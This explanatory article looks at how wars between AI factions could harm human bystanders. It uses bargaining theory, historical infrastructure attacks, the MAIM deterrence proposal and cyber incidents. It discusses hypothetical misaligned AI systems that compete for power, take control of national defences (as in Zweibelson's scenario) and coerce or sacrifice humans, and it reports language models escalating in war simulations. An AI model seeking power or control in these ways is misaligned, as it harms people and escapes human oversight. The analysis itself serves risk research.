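# Collateral harm to humanity from wars and arms races among AI systems

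## Humans as bystanders when AI systems fight

Most writing on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence is about whether a powerful AI system might turn against humanity. A smaller body of work covers what would happen if several powerful systems turned against each other. They might have conflicting goals and compete for computing hardware, energy or political control, much as states compete for territory. If the competition became violent, large numbers of people could die in a war that was not about them.

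No AI systems have ever waged war for goals of their own. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into the computers of outside organisations, fell far short of war. Claims about such wars rest mostly on political scientists' theories about states and on analogies with human wars, plus a few experiments with language models.

A *misaligned AI* has goals that conflict with what its developers and humanity want. An *AI faction* is one AI system, or a group acting together, that competes with others for power or resources. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein imagines several forms that a warring AI side could take, including a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical weaker agents, and a government of dissimilar ones. A future is *unipolar* if one AI system holds decisive power and *multipolar* if several do. A faction has a *decisive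 advantage* when its lead is large enough to defeat all rivals quickly. Rivals would have little chance against such a faction, so war among AI systems is mainly a danger in multipolar futures, or before one faction gains a decisive advantage.

### Three kinds of harm

*Bystander harm* is harm to people who are neither parties to a conflict nor its intended targets. Goldstein points out that AI data centres may be located in cities, so an attack on them could kill many people nearby. He has human attackers in mind, but an attack by a rival AI could have the same effect.

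A faction can also harm people deliberately to weaken or coerce a rival. It might threaten a population that the rival depends on or cares about, or kill the workers who keep the rival's power stations running. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, warns that advanced systems could bring new forms of coercion, with threats against humans directly or against the AI systems that act for them. Such victims fit the definition of a bystander poorly, since the attacker chooses them on purpose, but they are included here because the attacker's real target is the rival.

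Harm to humans can also be the aim, as when an AI system fights humanity for control or kills people to get them out of its way. Goldstein's paper is about this kind of war, which falls outside the subject of collateral harm. The two kinds of harm can be hard to separate, since a faction that bombs a city to destroy a rival's servers may also be content for the inhabitants to die.

### The bargaining account of war

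Wars destroy things, so two sides that could foresee the likely result would do better to agree on a division that reflects that result instead of fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that essentially two mechanisms can explain why rational sides fight anyway. Each side may hold private information that it has reason to misrepresent, or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal that both would prefer to war.

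In his model, sides A and B dispute a prize that they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. Fighting costs A *a* and B *b*. If the whole prize is worth 1 and neither side seeks or avoids risk, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *a* to war, and B will concede any share below *p* + *b* to avoid war. The shares between these limits form the *bargaining range*, the peaceful settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is *a* + *b*, the sum of the two sides' own costs.

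Suppose A and B are contesting a prize worth 100, A has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both sides do better with any peaceful split that gives A between 50 and 70.

Now suppose the war would also kill people who belong to neither side, a loss of 1,000 on the same scale, or ten times the prize. The bargaining range stays the same, because A and B bear only 20 of the 1,020 in total losses, and each side weighs only the losses it feels. Fearon mentions a similar explanation of war, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He calls such mechanisms very important empirically but sets them aside. Human leaders at least need soldiers and taxpayers, but an AI faction that ran its own machines might need neither. Human deaths would then affect its decision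 only if it cared about them.

If A weighs human losses at 0.02 of their full size, it loses an extra 20 from the war, and its floor falls from 50 to 30.

| Case | Least A accepts | Most B concedes to A | Width | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human loss | 50 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| Human loss of 1,000, nobody weighs it | 50 | 70 | 20 | 60 |
| A weighs it at 0.02 | 30 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| Both weigh it at 0.02 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 60 |

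Peace becomes easier to reach because the range of settlements both factions prefer to war has doubled. But B can push A into accepting less. If B makes a final offer, A will take anything over 30, whereas before it would have fought rather than take less than 50. Even if they settle at the midpoint of the range, A gets 10 less because it cares about humans. This loss disappears if B cares equally, so each faction has a reason to hope the other cares about humans and to appear not to care itself.

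### Private information

The extra room for a deal matters because the sides may disagree about who would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 50 and B at least 60. A prize of 100 is too small to satisfy both, but it would be enough if A accepted as little as 30.

Disagreement alone does not explain a war, since rational sides could compare what they know. Fearon argues that each side has a reason to bluff, so the other discounts what it hears, and that some facts lose their value once the enemy knows them. Before war broke out in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more about both armies. It could not have persuaded the Russians by announcing how good its forces were, and explaining its plan of attack might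 have ruined the plan.

Uncertainty about how much the other side minds fighting does similar damage, and here the weight A gives to the human loss can decide whether it risks war. Suppose A thinks B's losses from war are equally likely to be 10 or 35. A can ask for just under 70, which B will accept either way, or just under 95, which B will accept only if its losses would be 35. The higher demand gives A an even chance of getting about 95 and an even chance of a war worth 50 to it, for an average of about 72.5. A purely selfish A therefore makes the higher demand and runs a 50 per cent risk of war. If A gives the human loss a weight of 0.02, war is worth only 30 to it, the higher demand averages about 62.5, and A asks for just under 70 instead. In this example, any weight above 0.005 is enough to make A choose the lower demand.

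### Commitment problems

Two sides may also agree about everything and still have no deal that would hold. Fearon compares them to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. With no sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.5 when B does, A now needs 65 to refrain from attacking, but B will concede no more than 60. If A gave human losses a weight of 0.02, its minimum would fall to 45 and a deal would be possible again. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes war by itself. He thinks it more plausible that it narrows the range of acceptable deals and makes other problems harder to solve.

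A shift in power is harder to solve. If A is growing stronger, it will be able to demand more later, and it cannot commit now to holding back. B then fights early to avoid the worse terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

Slight care for humans does much less to prevent war when one side expects to grow weaker. Suppose that A and B divide a prize of 100 in every period, that each period counts for 0.9 of the one before, and that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.6 to 0.8 after the first period. If the winner takes all the prizes and B loses 10 by fighting, war now is worth 390 to B. The best peace that A can credibly offer is the whole first prize and then 19 a period, which is worth 271. If war also causes a human loss of 1,000 and B gives that loss a weight of 0.02, war is worth 370 and peace 253, so B still attacks. Even at a weight of 0.1,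 war is worth 290 and peace 181, because B's own stake is a long stream of prizes and the human deaths count only once.

Fearon's remaining case concerns prizes that are themselves sources of strength, such as high ground. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Fearon also accepted that an indivisible prize might cause war, though he found this less convincing. Powell (2006) argued that bargains better than war exist even over indivisible prizes, and he attributed the breakdown of bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power.

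### From states to AI systems

Goldstein applied the model to a war between AI systems and humanity, and thinks both of Fearon's mechanisms would be unusually strong in such a war. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. Developers cannot determine a system's plans by examining its internal workings, and AI systems and humans may draw different conclusions from the same data. Power would keep shifting as developers added data and computing power, perhaps in sudden jumps or through AI systems that improve themselves. Some of the likely disputes would be about power itself, so compromises would shift it too. Letting an AI system improve itself a little makes it a little stronger, and giving humans an off-switch makes it weaker. He also doubts that the two sides would settle on shared limits to the fighting.

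Only part of this applies to a war between AI systems. Two AI systems might understand each other better than humans understand either. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems may also be able to make credible commitments and open themselves to inspection in ways that states cannot, though they add that many of the supporting results are still theoretical. The argument from shifting power applies fully, because two factions that improve at different speeds face the same problem as A and B above. Humans would be in a worse position than in Goldstein's case. He excludes AI systems dramatically stronger than humans, since people do not bargain with the ants whose hill they step on. In a war between two such systems, humans could be harmed in the same way, without either side bargaining with them.

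The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, first set out its general concerns about bargaining between AI systems in a 2019 research agenda by Jesse Clifton. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a March 2021 article, Stefan Torges defines bargaining failure as an outcome in which each side ends up much worse off than it could have under a negotiated agreement, and he counts human extinction among the worst results. He argues that the danger would remain even if AI systems were aligned, in the sense of doing what their developers want. The American and Soviet governments of 1962 would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, but the Cuban Missile Crisis still brought them close to one.

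He does not expect intelligence to solve it either. A bargaining range contains many possible settlements, and two capable systems can disagree about which is fair. In the example above, A might insist on 65 because it is the stronger side, while B refuses to concede more than 55. They would then fight, even though any share for A from 50 to 70 is better for both than war. A system might hold to such a limit because a reputation for refusing bad offers protects it from exploitation. The systems could try to agree on a common standard of fairness, but each standard favors one of them, so they would have to bargain over that too. Torges thinks this problem is more likely between systems from different developers, because each has learned to deal with partners like those it met in training.

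Torges draws his evidence from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Average offers from Western students usually fell between 42 and 48 per cent, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. It is less clear whether such differences make dealings between cultures go worse, and Torges calls the evidence weak. He also grants that advanced systems might be reasonable enough to settle on a standard by argument, though nothing guarantees that training will select for this.

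In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, Rivera and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models they tested escalated in some form, even from neutral starting conditions. The experimenters had assigned the models their roles, so the result is more relevant to the use of AI as a military adviser than to AI factions with aims of their own.

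Hammond and colleagues' definition of conflict can easily leave out bystanders. They define conflict as any outcome, among agents whose goals partly overlap, that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. A war between two AI systems qualifies because both could have done better. A settlement that suited both systems but starved everyone else would count only if the people who starved were included among the agents.

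## Attacks on power grids, data centres and supply chains

An AI faction needs computing power to plan, fight and run its machines. The computers sit in large buildings that cannot move and need a constant supply of electricity, cooling and fast data links. A rival could disable them without hitting the servers. According to Mint's *Decoded* (2026), a news explainer on recent attacks, damage to power distribution or cooling equipment can shut a data centre down, and repairs may take a long time if parts are scarce.

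The rival could also attack the supplies the data centre depends on. A faction that lost access to chip plants could keep using its existing chips, but could not add more or replace any it lost. Cutting undersea cables would disconnect its distant sites from each other, and cutting off fuel would stop gas-fired power stations and back-up generators.

People need chips for cars, phones and medical equipment, and fuel to grow and deliver food. Undersea cables carry nearly all internet traffic between continents. The Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes, closed during the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. According to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026), the closure also delayed some data centre projects in the Gulf.

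A power station is a *dual-use object*, meaning it serves both military and civilian needs. An attacker might disable it with bombs, drones, malware or an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics. Any of these attacks would cut off electricity to the people the station supplies.

### What happens after a blackout

If an attacker destroyed the large transformers that feed both a city and the data centres outside it, the blackout could last much longer than an ordinary one, because replacements can take a year or more to make and deliver.

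In a power cut, traffic lights, lifts and electric trains stop at once. Hospitals switch to generators, which under American safety codes must supply critical equipment within ten seconds. Card machines and cash machines fail unless they have their own power and can still connect to their bank's systems. When Spain and Portugal lost power in April 2025, many shops could take only cash, and people who had none could not buy food. Mobile phone masts have batteries that typically last a few hours, after which people cannot call an ambulance from a mobile phone.

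Food begins to spoil on the first day of a blackout. According to US government guidance, a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48. Supermarkets cannot easily restock, because warehouses, cold stores and ordering systems need electricity too.

Water often lasts a little longer because many towns pump it into raised tanks, which can keep taps running for some hours, sometimes up to a day. Once the tanks are empty, the pressure falls and dirty water can leak into the pipes through cracks. Treatment works without power can no longer filter or disinfect properly, and when sewage pumps stop, raw sewage can overflow into rivers that supply other towns with drinking water. During the blackout of August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Canada, Cleveland's water pumps stopped and the city told residents to boil their water.

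Hospitals then begin to run short of fuel. The main American accrediting body expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside help but does not require them to store enough diesel for that long. Deliveries depend on fuel depots that need electricity to run their pumps. Patients who use oxygen machines at home are in danger much earlier.

The 2003 blackout lasted only a day or two in most places, but Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that it caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City. Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria in September 2017. Nishant Kishore and colleagues surveyed 3,299 households there and found that they had gone an average of 84 days without electricity and 68 days without water by the end of the year. The households blamed delayed or interrupted medical care for about a third of the deaths that followed the storm. The survey implied 4,645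 extra deaths, with a range of 793 to 8,498, while researchers at George Washington University used death records to estimate 2,975. Both figures include deaths caused by the storm itself, so neither is an estimate for the blackout alone.

Puerto Rico also received fuel, generators and repair crews from outside. A war between AI systems might black out the places that would otherwise send help.

### Iraq in 1991

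The Gulf War is the closest historical case of an attacker shutting down a whole country's electricity. Coalition aircraft attacked Iraq's power stations, fuel stores and communications during the 43-day war. A later study for the US Air Force found that the attacks had damaged, destroyed or cut off about 88 per cent of Iraq's generating capacity.

An international team of public health workers, independent of the Iraqi authorities, then surveyed households across the country. *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio and colleagues, 1992) reported the results. Interviewers visited 271 clusters of 25 to 30 households and asked every woman aged 15 to 49 for the birth and death dates of all her children born since the start of 1985. The survey covered 16,076 children, of whom 768 had died. After adjustment for age, the death rate once the war began was 3.2 times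 the earlier rate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). From this the team estimated that over 46,900 more children than expected died between January and August 1991.

Death rates rose by a factor of 1.8 among babies in their first month, but by about 4 among older infants and young children. This pattern fits deaths from dirty water, infection and hunger, since deaths in the first month have more to do with birth itself.

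The survey does not show how many of these deaths the bombing of the power stations caused. The UN had imposed sanctions in August 1990, and according to *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017), the country had been importing roughly 70 per cent of its food. Ascherio and colleagues blamed the war and the sanctions together. The rise was also far greater in the north (5.3 times) and the south (3.4 times) than in Baghdad (1.7 times). After the war, the government crushed uprisings in the north and south, driving huge numbers of people from their homes. If the loss of electricity had been the main cause everywhere, the rise in Baghdad would probably have been larger.

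Researchers also dispute whether child deaths rose as much as people once thought. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children*, a study of Iraqi children's health in 2000, cites Blacker and colleagues' estimate of 380,000 to 480,000 deaths due to the war and sanctions from 1991 to 1998, and Mason and colleagues' estimate of no more than 68,000 from 1991 to 1996.

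The demographer Tim Dyson, who later changed his mind, concluded in *Child mortality in Iraq since 1990* (2006) that the rate had been greatly elevated from 1991 to 2003. By the time he published *New evidence on child mortality in Iraq* (2009), two more surveys had appeared, and neither showed a sharp rise in the early 1990s. In 2017, Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated a 1999 survey, carried out with Unicef, that had been the main evidence for a huge and lasting rise.

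Different interviewers conducted the 1991 survey, so the manipulation in 1999 does not directly discredit it. An increase that lasted only eight months would also look much smaller in estimates averaged over several years. The later surveys still count against the high figure, and 46,900 is best treated as a disputed estimate of the combined effect of bombing, sanctions and civil war.

### Ukraine's power grid

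Russia began large-scale strikes on Ukraine's electricity system in October 2022. UN human rights monitors counted nine waves of such attacks between March and August 2024. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in 2024 that the country had lost about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, half its peak use the previous winter.

Ukrainians who lose electricity often lose heat as well, because large plants in many cities produce both and send hot water to apartment blocks through shared pipes. In January 2026, after another Russian attack, Kyiv's mayor, Vitali Klitschko, said that about half of the capital's apartment blocks had no heating and urged residents to leave for a while if they could.

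Ukraine's grid did not collapse for good, partly because engineers repaired it between attacks, neighbouring countries supplied electricity and equipment, and the operator rationed the remaining power through scheduled cuts. Russia also attacked in waves, building up enough missiles and drones for each one. An AI faction with enough weapons might instead try to destroy the generating plants, the spare transformers and the roads to them in a single attack. Ukraine's experience is therefore better evidence about a long war between roughly matched sides than about a sudden attack.

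### Data centres under fire

In early March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close to a third in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which confirmed the damage on its status page. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes AWS as describing structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, nobody had used physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure before, and Iran very probably chose the UAE sites on purpose.

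Tom's Hardware's *Drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE and Bahrain* reported that customers of several large banks in the Emirates, two payment firms and the delivery and taxi app Careem had trouble using their services. Chan described the disruption as localised and limited. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* claimed that the outage had cut the country's more than 11 million expatriate workers off from their main financial tools, but that figure is the size of the expatriate population, and nobody appears to have counted how many of them lost access.

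The damage grew worse. AWS divides each region into at least three zones, each with one or more data centres, so that the others can take over if one fails. In April a second zone in Bahrain went down, which took the whole region offline. In September the company said that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the three UAE zones. Most customers had moved or restored their data elsewhere by then, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The company said the damage went beyond what its systems are "designed to withstand", according to *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times. Spare capacity planned for accidents is much less useful against repeated attacks.

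Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. AWS would not comment. An analysis from Georgia Tech cites researchers at *Just Security*, a law and policy journal, who noted that US rules require providers to keep government and military data in the United States or on American bases unless they have special permission. The analysis suggests that Iran may have wanted to disrupt the world economy instead. If so, the data centres' civilian use was part of the reason to attack them.

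Iran and the United States had between them attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region by August, including an Iranian one that the United States hit, according to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent (2026).

Russia and Ukraine began doing the same in the autumn. Goldstein's worry about data centres in cities had already come true in a Russian strike on a building in a Kyiv business centre. The strike killed four people and cut off the internet for 100,000 households, according to TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026).

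Ukraine replied between 8 and 18 October with strikes on three data centres of the internet company Yandex, one that the bank Sberbank was building, and one belonging to the social media company VK. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026), Russians lost access to banking services, shops' websites and the national railway's site, and parts of Yandex's systems were still recovering more than a week later. The Yandex buildings held three supercomputers with advanced American chips, Mint reports. Samuel Bendett, an analyst of Russian military technology, told the Kyiv Independent that the strikes would significantly set back Russia's AI development. The strikes took down email and payments along with the supercomputers, and a rival AI faction that attacked such machines would do the same harm to the public.

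None of these attacks came close to disabling a society. Experts cited by the Kyiv Independent thought that Russia would have to strike about a hundred sites in Ukraine continuously to have much effect, because the country's internet is so decentralised. An accidental fire at a Strasbourg data centre in 2021 may have disrupted more websites than some of the strikes did. It took down more than 3.6 million, according to DW, and many customers lost their data for good because their backups were in the same building.

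### The MAIM proposal

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) called their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

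Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build an AI system far more capable than people gives its rivals a reason to sabotage the project. If the state succeeds, it may dominate them, and if it loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. Since data centres are hard to protect, each state should expect others to disable any project they find threatening enough, and should hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the great powers are already in this position.

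Their example of an escalation ladder has five stages.

| Stage | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the AI model, secretly spoils its training, makes chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Launches cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deletes code |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centres or their power plants |
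| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centres at once, threatens targets unrelated to AI |

Bystanders would barely notice the first two stages. At the third, power plants become targets, and people nearby could lose electricity before anyone fires a missile. At the last stage, there is no clear limit on what an attacker might hit.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. To limit the damage, they recommend that states agree on what each stage means, leave ordinary consumer services alone, and build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This would protect people from explosions, but an attack on a remote data centre that takes its electricity from the public grid could still cause a blackout in a distant city.

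The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected that states would struggle to see how close a rival was to a dangerous breakthrough, so they might miss a real one or attack a harmless project by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem and suggested inspections, including by AI systems that would report whether a site was breaking the rules without revealing its secrets. They called the idea speculative. A state that suspected its rival of cheating might also not trust the report.

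The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect. A nuclear power promises to retaliate if someone attacks it, and an attack is usually obvious. Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack first to stop a rival's AI project. The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq carried on with a secret nuclear programme. A state that lost a costly data centre might regard the strike as an act of war and hit back at the attacker's cities or power stations.

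The attacks of 2026 provide evidence for both sides. They confirm that data centres are hard to defend, as the proposal assumes. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine struck sites running everyday services, not projects to build a dangerous new AI system. The Emirates have begun to consider underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against burying them, partly because rivals could conclude that the state is preparing to escape the threat of sabotage. They estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build.

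MAIM is about governments, which have their own populations to protect. If AI factions threatened each other in the same way, they would keep a promise to spare human cities only if both had some reason to do so.

### Zweibelson's scenario

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University Press, the military theorist Zweibelson (2026) gives a fictional account of a war that AI systems fight without ever attacking a person. The story begins in 2026 and 2027, when American and Chinese companies build systems more capable than any human. Western policy forbids these systems to harm anyone. Over the next few years, the systems make enormous advances in medicine, energy and defence, and the two countries enter an "AI Cold War".

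The American system asks for control of all the country's defences, arguing that only it can stop a Chinese attack. It takes over on 27 May 2030. Within 12 hours the Chinese system judges the threat to be almost certain and responds across the world. The two systems destroy each other in ways that humans cannot see, and neither country is sure who won. A few hours later nearly all advanced technology has stopped working, nobody knows how to rebuild it, and humanity is back to seventeenth-century technology.

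This is a war over a shift in power, like those in Fearon's model. The prohibition on harming people makes little difference, because they lose everything that keeps them alive even if nobody attacks them directly. Earth had perhaps 500 or 600 million people in the mid-seventeenth century and has more than eight billion now. Without modern farming, transport and sanitation, most of them would probably starve or die of disease, a consequence Zweibelson leaves out.

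Zweibelson does not explain why the two systems would have to ruin almost all technology to beat each other, or why engineers could not restart at least some power stations and factories. Ukraine has kept much of its grid running through years of attacks. Survivors would also still have knowledge, in books and in their own heads, that people in the seventeenth century lacked. The scenario is best read as a worst case in which everything people rely on has become part of the systems that are fighting.

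### Whether shared dependence restrains attackers

If two AI factions and the human population all used the same grid, each faction would harm itself by destroying it. This might protect people even if neither faction cared about them. Human wars offer some evidence that such protection can work. Russian gas kept flowing to Europe through Ukraine for almost three years after the 2022 invasion, because both countries earned money from it, and stopped only when the contract ran out in January 2025. During those years Russia repeatedly bombed Ukrainian power stations, which brought it no benefit, so the restraint covered only infrastructure that benefited both countries.

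Rivals that depend on separate facilities may attack each other's even when both sides are equally vulnerable. A pro-war Russian blogger quoted by the Kyiv Independent said that both sides had informally treated data centres as off limits until Russia attacked them. Russia did so even though around 80 per cent of its own data centres, by one former Yandex manager's estimate, are in and around Moscow, where Ukrainian drones can reach them. Fear of retaliation may have delayed the first strike but did not prevent it.

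A simple example shows when a shared grid would protect people. Suppose factions A and B each start with 100 units of computing power, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the computing power that survives. A is considering whether to destroy the public grid.

| A's reliance on the grid | B's reliance on the grid | A has left | B has left | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
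| 80% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 20% | 80% | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 80% | 20% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 80 | 50% |

Suppose two AI factions, A and B, are fighting over a prize worth 100, and each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If both rely on the power grid equally, destroying it does not change A's chance. If both rely on it heavily, A would also lose most of its computing power, so it has a strong reason to leave the grid alone. If only B relies on it heavily, destroying it would raise A's chance to 80 per cent, a gain worth 30. Slight concern for humans might not outweigh this gain. If the blackout caused a human loss of 1,000 on the same scale, a faction that gave this loss a weight of 0.02 would count it as 20 and attack anyway. Only a weight above 0.03 would change its decision.

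Some developers are already building their own electricity supply. The AI company xAI, for instance, has run gas turbines beside its data centres in Memphis. In the example, the danger is greatest when one faction has finished building its own supply and the other has not. The slower faction might attack the new generators before they were ready.

Once both factions generated their own power, they would gain little by destroying the public grid and would attack each other's generators and fuel supplies instead. Many of those generators would burn gas from pipelines that also serve homes and ordinary power stations. In Texas in February 2021, power cuts shut down equipment at gas fields, and the shortage of gas then stopped more power stations. A strike on gas supplies could therefore still cause a blackout for everyone else. If the factions used solar panels or reactors that served only their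 own machines, strikes on them would do less harm to the public, except near a damaged reactor. But the factions would then have no reason of their own to defend the grid or repair it if it failed.

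## Cyber conflict between autonomous agents and its civilian victims

An AI faction could attack a rival's software without damaging its buildings. This would be cheaper than an air strike and easier to deny, but harder to confine to the rival. Data centres run many of the same programs as hospitals, banks and shops, so an attack that exploits a flaw in one of those programs could affect every other computer that runs it.

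A faction that found such a flaw would have a reason to keep it secret, because it could use the flaw against its rival only until the software's maker fixed it. Everyone else would stay exposed in the meantime. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the US National Security Agency used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. By then someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. The tool appeared online in April 2017, and within three months attackers had used it to spread two highly destructive programs, WannaCry and NotPetya, around the world.

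Attackers may not know who depends on the software they target. Hackers who attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use also caused fridges at British meat suppliers to warm up, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*.

Some attacks use a *worm*, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Its author decides where it starts but may have little control over where it spreads.

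Attackers also hijack strangers' machines and operate from them. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked machines under one operator's control, and owners often don't know that their camera or router is part of one. If two factions wanted the same machines, each would gain by driving the other out or by wrecking the machines so that neither could use them.

Attackers also hide their identity by working through strangers' machines. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, intruders got into hundreds of Pentagon computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. Attackers can also plant false clues. The hackers who disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea left traces that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged Russian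 military intelligence officers. An AI faction that retaliated within minutes would have no time to investigate, and might strike a third faction or a hospital whose computers the attacker had hijacked.

### Programs that fought over the same machines

Programs have already competed for control of strangers' computers, though people wrote them and none could make its own plans. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through Windows computers and made many of them restart repeatedly. A week later somebody released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia was programmed to delete itself in 2004.

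The Welchia worm may have been meant to help, but it searched for new computers so aggressively that it clogged the networks it was on. Air Canada's check-in desks slowed down and flights left late. Press reports said the worm used three-quarters of the capacity of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September, the State Department's system for checking visa applicants failed for about nine hours after Welchia infected the department's computers. An AI faction that removed a rival's programs from public networks could cause the same kind of disruption, even if it meant to help the networks' owners.

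The contest over household devices began in 2016 with Mirai, a program that hijacked poorly protected cameras, video recorders and routers and deleted competing programs from them. Manos Antonakakis and colleagues estimated in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) that it controlled 600,000 devices at its peak. Its operators used them to flood websites with traffic. On 21 October 2016 such a flood hit Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, and many Americans could not reach Twitter, Netflix and other services for much of the day. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was probably targeting gaming services such as Sony's PlayStation Network, in which case most of the people affected were bystanders.

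A month later someone tried to take over Deutsche Telekom's routers with a version of Mirai. The attempt failed, but it crashed the routers, and about 900,000 customers had trouble with their internet, telephone or television service.

Researchers found Hajime, a rival to Mirai, in October 2016. It took over the same kinds of device, closed the openings that Mirai used and displayed a message saying that its author was "just a white hat", meaning a well-intentioned hacker. Symantec estimated that it had infected tens of thousands of devices, while Kaspersky counted almost 300,000 in April 2017. Nobody has reported an attack by Hajime. Its protection disappeared whenever a device restarted, and until then the owner depended on the good intentions of the stranger who controlled it.

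BrickerBot, which appeared in March 2017, damaged vulnerable devices so badly that nobody could hijack them. Its author, who called himself Janit0r, claimed that it had disabled more than two million devices by April and ten million by the end of the year, but nobody has confirmed these figures. In April, customers of Sierra Tel, a small Californian telephone company, lost their connections when their modems stopped working. The company ran out of replacements and needed almost two weeks to get everyone back online. Janit0r said that BrickerBot had been active on the network, but that another program had infected many of the modems at the same time, so he could not be sure which had done the damage. In July, about 60,000 modems failed at two state-owned Indian telephone companies, and he claimed responsibility.

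BrickerBot, which disabled insecure devices to keep Mirai from using them, was worse for the devices' owners than Mirai was. A camera hijacked by Mirai usually kept working, because the hijacker needed it to. In a conflict between AI factions, the faction that relied less on hijacked public machines would have more to gain from destroying them, as it would with a shared power grid.

### NotPetya, WannaCry and Viasat

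Attacks by governments have cost bystanders much more. On 27 June 2017, according to the American and British governments, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims could not recover their files by paying. Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine also used the program, and NotPetya spread from those offices through the companies' networks worldwide.

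NotPetya forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers, and Maersk put its loss at 250 to 300 million dollars. FedEx reported about 400 million dollars in costs at its European subsidiary TNT, and the drug maker Merck claimed 1.4 billion from its insurers. Tom Bossert, a former White House adviser, confirmed to Andy Greenberg of *Wired* a US government estimate of more than ten billion dollars in total damage. The program also infected Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. Russia's own exposure did not restrain the attackers, perhaps because they had not foreseen how far the program would spread.

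Many of the losses fell on companies that NotPetya never infected. In *Pirates without Borders* (2020), Matteo Crosignani, Marco Macchiavelli and André Silva found that the damage spread from infected firms to their customers, and that the total fall in profits was about four times the fall at the infected firms alone. Patients suffered as well. According to American prosecutors, a hospital group in Pennsylvania lost the computer systems it used for surgery, heart care and radiology for about a week.

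WannaCry had struck the previous month. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for it. England's National Health Service (NHS) was not a specific target, according to Britain's National Audit Office, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. WannaCry infected 34 of them, and the other 46 had trouble partly because staff shut systems down as a precaution. The NHS identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was over 19,000. In five areas, some emergency patients had to travel further.

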